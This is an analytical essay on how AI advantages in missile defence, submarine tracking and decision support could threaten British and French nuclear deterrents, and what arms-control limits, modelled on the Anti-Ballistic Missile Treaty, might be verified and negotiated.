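A president could keep sole authority to launch while AI detected an attack, judged its severity and ranked the possible responses. Shanahan quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling senators in 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so that leaders know where their information comes from.

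How much protection the human provides depends on how often he or she overrules the machine, so two governments could both truthfully say that a human controls launch and still run different risks. Suppose each uses an AI system that wrongly recommends launching in 1 per cent of crises. The risk per crisis falls to 0.1 per cent if officers reject nine out of ten wrong recommendations, but only to 0.9 per cent if they are rushed and reject one in ten.

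Outsiders could not tell these two governments apart. Inspectors would need to see the warning software, the messages and the officers' instructions. No nuclear state is likely to show them these, and a government could change the software after they left. Domestic checks are more promising. In its defence act for the 2025 financial year, the US Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. If Congress suspects a breach, it can question officials and withhold money, which a foreign government cannot do.

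Human control of launch benefits a middle power mainly by lowering the risk of accidental nuclear war. It does not protect a small arsenal from a state with a decisive AI advantage, since a human in that state can still order a disarming strike.

### The treaty that helped Britain and France

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. From 1974 each side could have up to 100 interceptors at a single site. The treaty also restricted large radars and banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side checked the other's compliance mainly with satellites and agreed not to interfere with them. The United States found at least one serious violation this way, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that its satellites detected in 1983. The Soviet Union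 admitted the breach in 1989.

Britain and France never joined the treaty, but it protected them by limiting the defences their missiles had to overcome. The next table shows what different limits would mean for the 40 warheads on one British submarine. It assumes no decoys and independent shots, spread as evenly as possible among the warheads. The 55 per cent accuracy is the figure for present American interceptors in Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

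| Interceptors allowed | Chance of stopping all 40 at 55 per cent accuracy | At 90 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Almost none | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 200 | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 360 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

At today's accuracy, a limit of 100 interceptors would preserve the British deterrent even if the leader hid 20 more, because the chance of stopping every warhead would still be only about 2 per cent. But better software could raise accuracy without adding interceptors, so the old limit would protect Britain much less against an AI leader. A new treaty would also have to restrict flight tests, radars or whole types of interceptor.

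A treaty between the United States and China might also set the limit on interceptors too high to help Britain. If China fired all of its roughly 620 warheads against 360 American interceptors of present quality, about 420 would get through. China could accept a limit at that level, but the same defence would probably stop every warhead from a British submarine that carried no decoys.

### What a treaty could limit and check

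In his shorter article, Pimpale suggests capping satellite constellations, interceptors and the computing power used for military research. Limits on tracking submarines and on cyberattacks against nuclear command would address the other threats to a small force. The judgements in this table are inferences from how each technology works.

| Limit | What outsiders could check | What would stay hidden | What the leader might get in return |
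|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | Silos, radars, rocket launches, flight tests | The purpose of some satellites; the quality of the software | Limits on rival missiles and interceptors |
| Tracking missile submarines | Large vessels in port; activity near a submarine base | Whether anyone is following a submarine | More safety for its own submarines |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | Very little | Intrusions and planted code | Fewer attacks on its own command, and fewer false alarms |
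| Computing for military research | Large data centres and chip deliveries | What the computers are working on | The same limits on rivals |

Interceptors are the easiest to limit because a defence against even one submarine's missiles takes a lot of hardware. A ban on interceptors in orbit would be especially valuable, since they can hit a missile before it releases its decoys. Other states could watch for tests against rising rockets, though a government could disguise some interceptors as ordinary satellites.

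Submarine tracking is harder to restrict, because a navy cannot prove that someone is following its submarine without revealing where the submarine is. The ships and sensors used for tracking also have legitimate uses, including British and French efforts to find Russian submarines. A keep-out zone around each base would be more practical, since the defender already watches those waters. International law requires foreign submarines to surface within territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. On an open coast, four hunters that each detected submarines within 10 km could cover the edge of a 22 km semicircle. Extending the zone to 100 km would raise the number needed to sixteen. The gain would be smaller at Faslane, where the surrounding land forces submarines through narrower water. An AI leader with cheap drones could also afford the extra hunters.

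A promise to stay out of nuclear command networks would depend almost entirely on trust. The best argument for it is that an intrusion meant for spying can look like preparation for war. The United States has accepted some cyber diplomacy. In its *Explanation of vote*, it said it was pleased to join the consensus on the UN's cyber-security talks, although that consensus did not set a rule on nuclear command.

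Computing power is easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether its use is military or civilian because the same chips can be used to design a commercial rocket or an interceptor. If a leader used 2 per cent of its computing power for weapons research, it could double that effort by moving another 2 per cent from civilian work. Inspectors who saw only the buildings and electricity bills would not notice the change. A limit on all advanced computing would be easier to check, but the leader would have to give up commercial growth as well as weapons.

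### Why would the leader sign?

Pimpale objects that the leader has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the weaker side. He argues that arms control has worked only when both sides bore similar burdens.

The behaviour of the United States and China in September 2026 fits this argument. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) reports that the American representative at the UN Security Council rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and cooperation. President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else, and intended to stay ahead.

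The state leading in AI might still sign an agreement out of fear for its own safety. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent may put its missiles on hair-trigger alert, and a false alarm could then cause a launch that destroys the leading state's cities. Rendall and colleagues add that a state racing for superintelligence could lose control of its own AI.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a choice between two states, then argues against it. Each state gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that this case understates the dangers to the racer, including preventive war. If those dangers took 1.5 points from each racer, racing alone would bring only 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint.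 A state would then do better to hold back if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence, which gives middle powers with trusted inspectors something to offer.

Uncertainty about who will lead is another reason to sign a treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values being able to disarm others at 100 and being disarmed at −300. A treaty that prevents both is attractive to it as long as it puts its own chance of leading below 75 per cent. A treaty is therefore easier to get early, when states are less sure who will lead. With the same values, a government that is 90 per cent sure of leading, as Trump's speech suggests his may be, would refuse.

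Allies can add some pressure. In December 1984 Margaret Thatcher got Ronald Reagan to agree that deploying his planned space-based defences would have to be negotiated, because of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Britain could ask for a similar commitment today in exchange for continued US use of the Fylingdales radar. But an AI leader with its own warning satellites would need the radar less, and Washington could respond by threatening to stop servicing Britain's Trident missiles.

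The history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted equal limits on missile defences, but for different reasons. Moscow feared superior American technology, while Washington wanted to slow the growth of the Soviet missile force and got a separate agreement that froze the number of launchers. A leading state can therefore trade an advantage in one field for something it wants in another. A state that leads in AI might accept limits on its interceptors in return for limits on Chinese or Russian missiles, or for secure supplies of chips.

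That bargain depended on the Soviet Union having something to trade. By 2001 Russia was much weaker, and President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. France and Germany had wanted to keep the treaty, but they had no say because they were not parties to it. It still lasted thirty years, covering almost the whole life of Britain's Polaris force. A similar agreement signed before any state had a decisive AI advantage might give small nuclear states time to build new missiles and submarines, but it would probably not survive once a state gained one.

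### What different middle powers want

Britain and France favour limits on superpower defences but have long resisted limits on their own forces. In 1982 Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to reduce Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, the combined number of British and French missiles. Britain and France refused to let the superpowers count their forces in this way. In 1983 François Mitterrand told the UN General Assembly that France would join nuclear reductions only on several conditions, including an end to the race in anti-missile, anti-submarine and anti-satellite weapons. Similar limits would protect France from an AI leader today.

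Equal percentage cuts would also hurt small forces more. If every nuclear state gave up a quarter of its missile submarines, the United States would still have ten or eleven of its fourteen. Britain would have three and would struggle to keep one always at sea. Openness about numbers and patrols would also be a bigger problem for small states, because they rely more on secrecy. France has just stopped publishing the size of its arsenal.

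Mexico, Austria, Brazil and Ireland want nuclear weapons abolished, so they have little reason to help Britain keep its submarines hidden. They support human control as a temporary safeguard. Zimbabwe (2025) made the same point when it voted for the resolution on nuclear command, insisting that its vote did not condone any use of nuclear weapons.

Those four countries also joined Belgium, New Zealand and Panama in proposing talks on rules for autonomous weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the attempt failed in Geneva in November 2026. The talks run by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and activists blamed Russia and the United States. The conference agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. The General Assembly decides by vote, so a single country cannot block it, but it cannot make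 the nuclear states comply.

States under an American guarantee have more mixed aims. Japan leads a yearly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which 150 countries supported in October 2026, but it abstained on the one about AI in nuclear command. Japan, South Korea and Poland also want their own interceptors against their neighbours' missiles, so they might oppose a general limit on missile defence. They could even welcome American counterforce weapons if these made the guarantee more believable.

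A treaty could allow regional defences while limiting those that threaten British and French missiles. The United States and Russia drafted a rule like this in 1997, but it never took effect. It would have permitted interceptors no faster than 3 km a second if they were not tested against targets faster than 5 km a second or with a range above 3,500 km. British and French submarine missiles can fly much farther than that, so a similar rule would let Japan and Poland defend themselves against shorter-range missiles without allowing tests against missiles like Britain's and France's.
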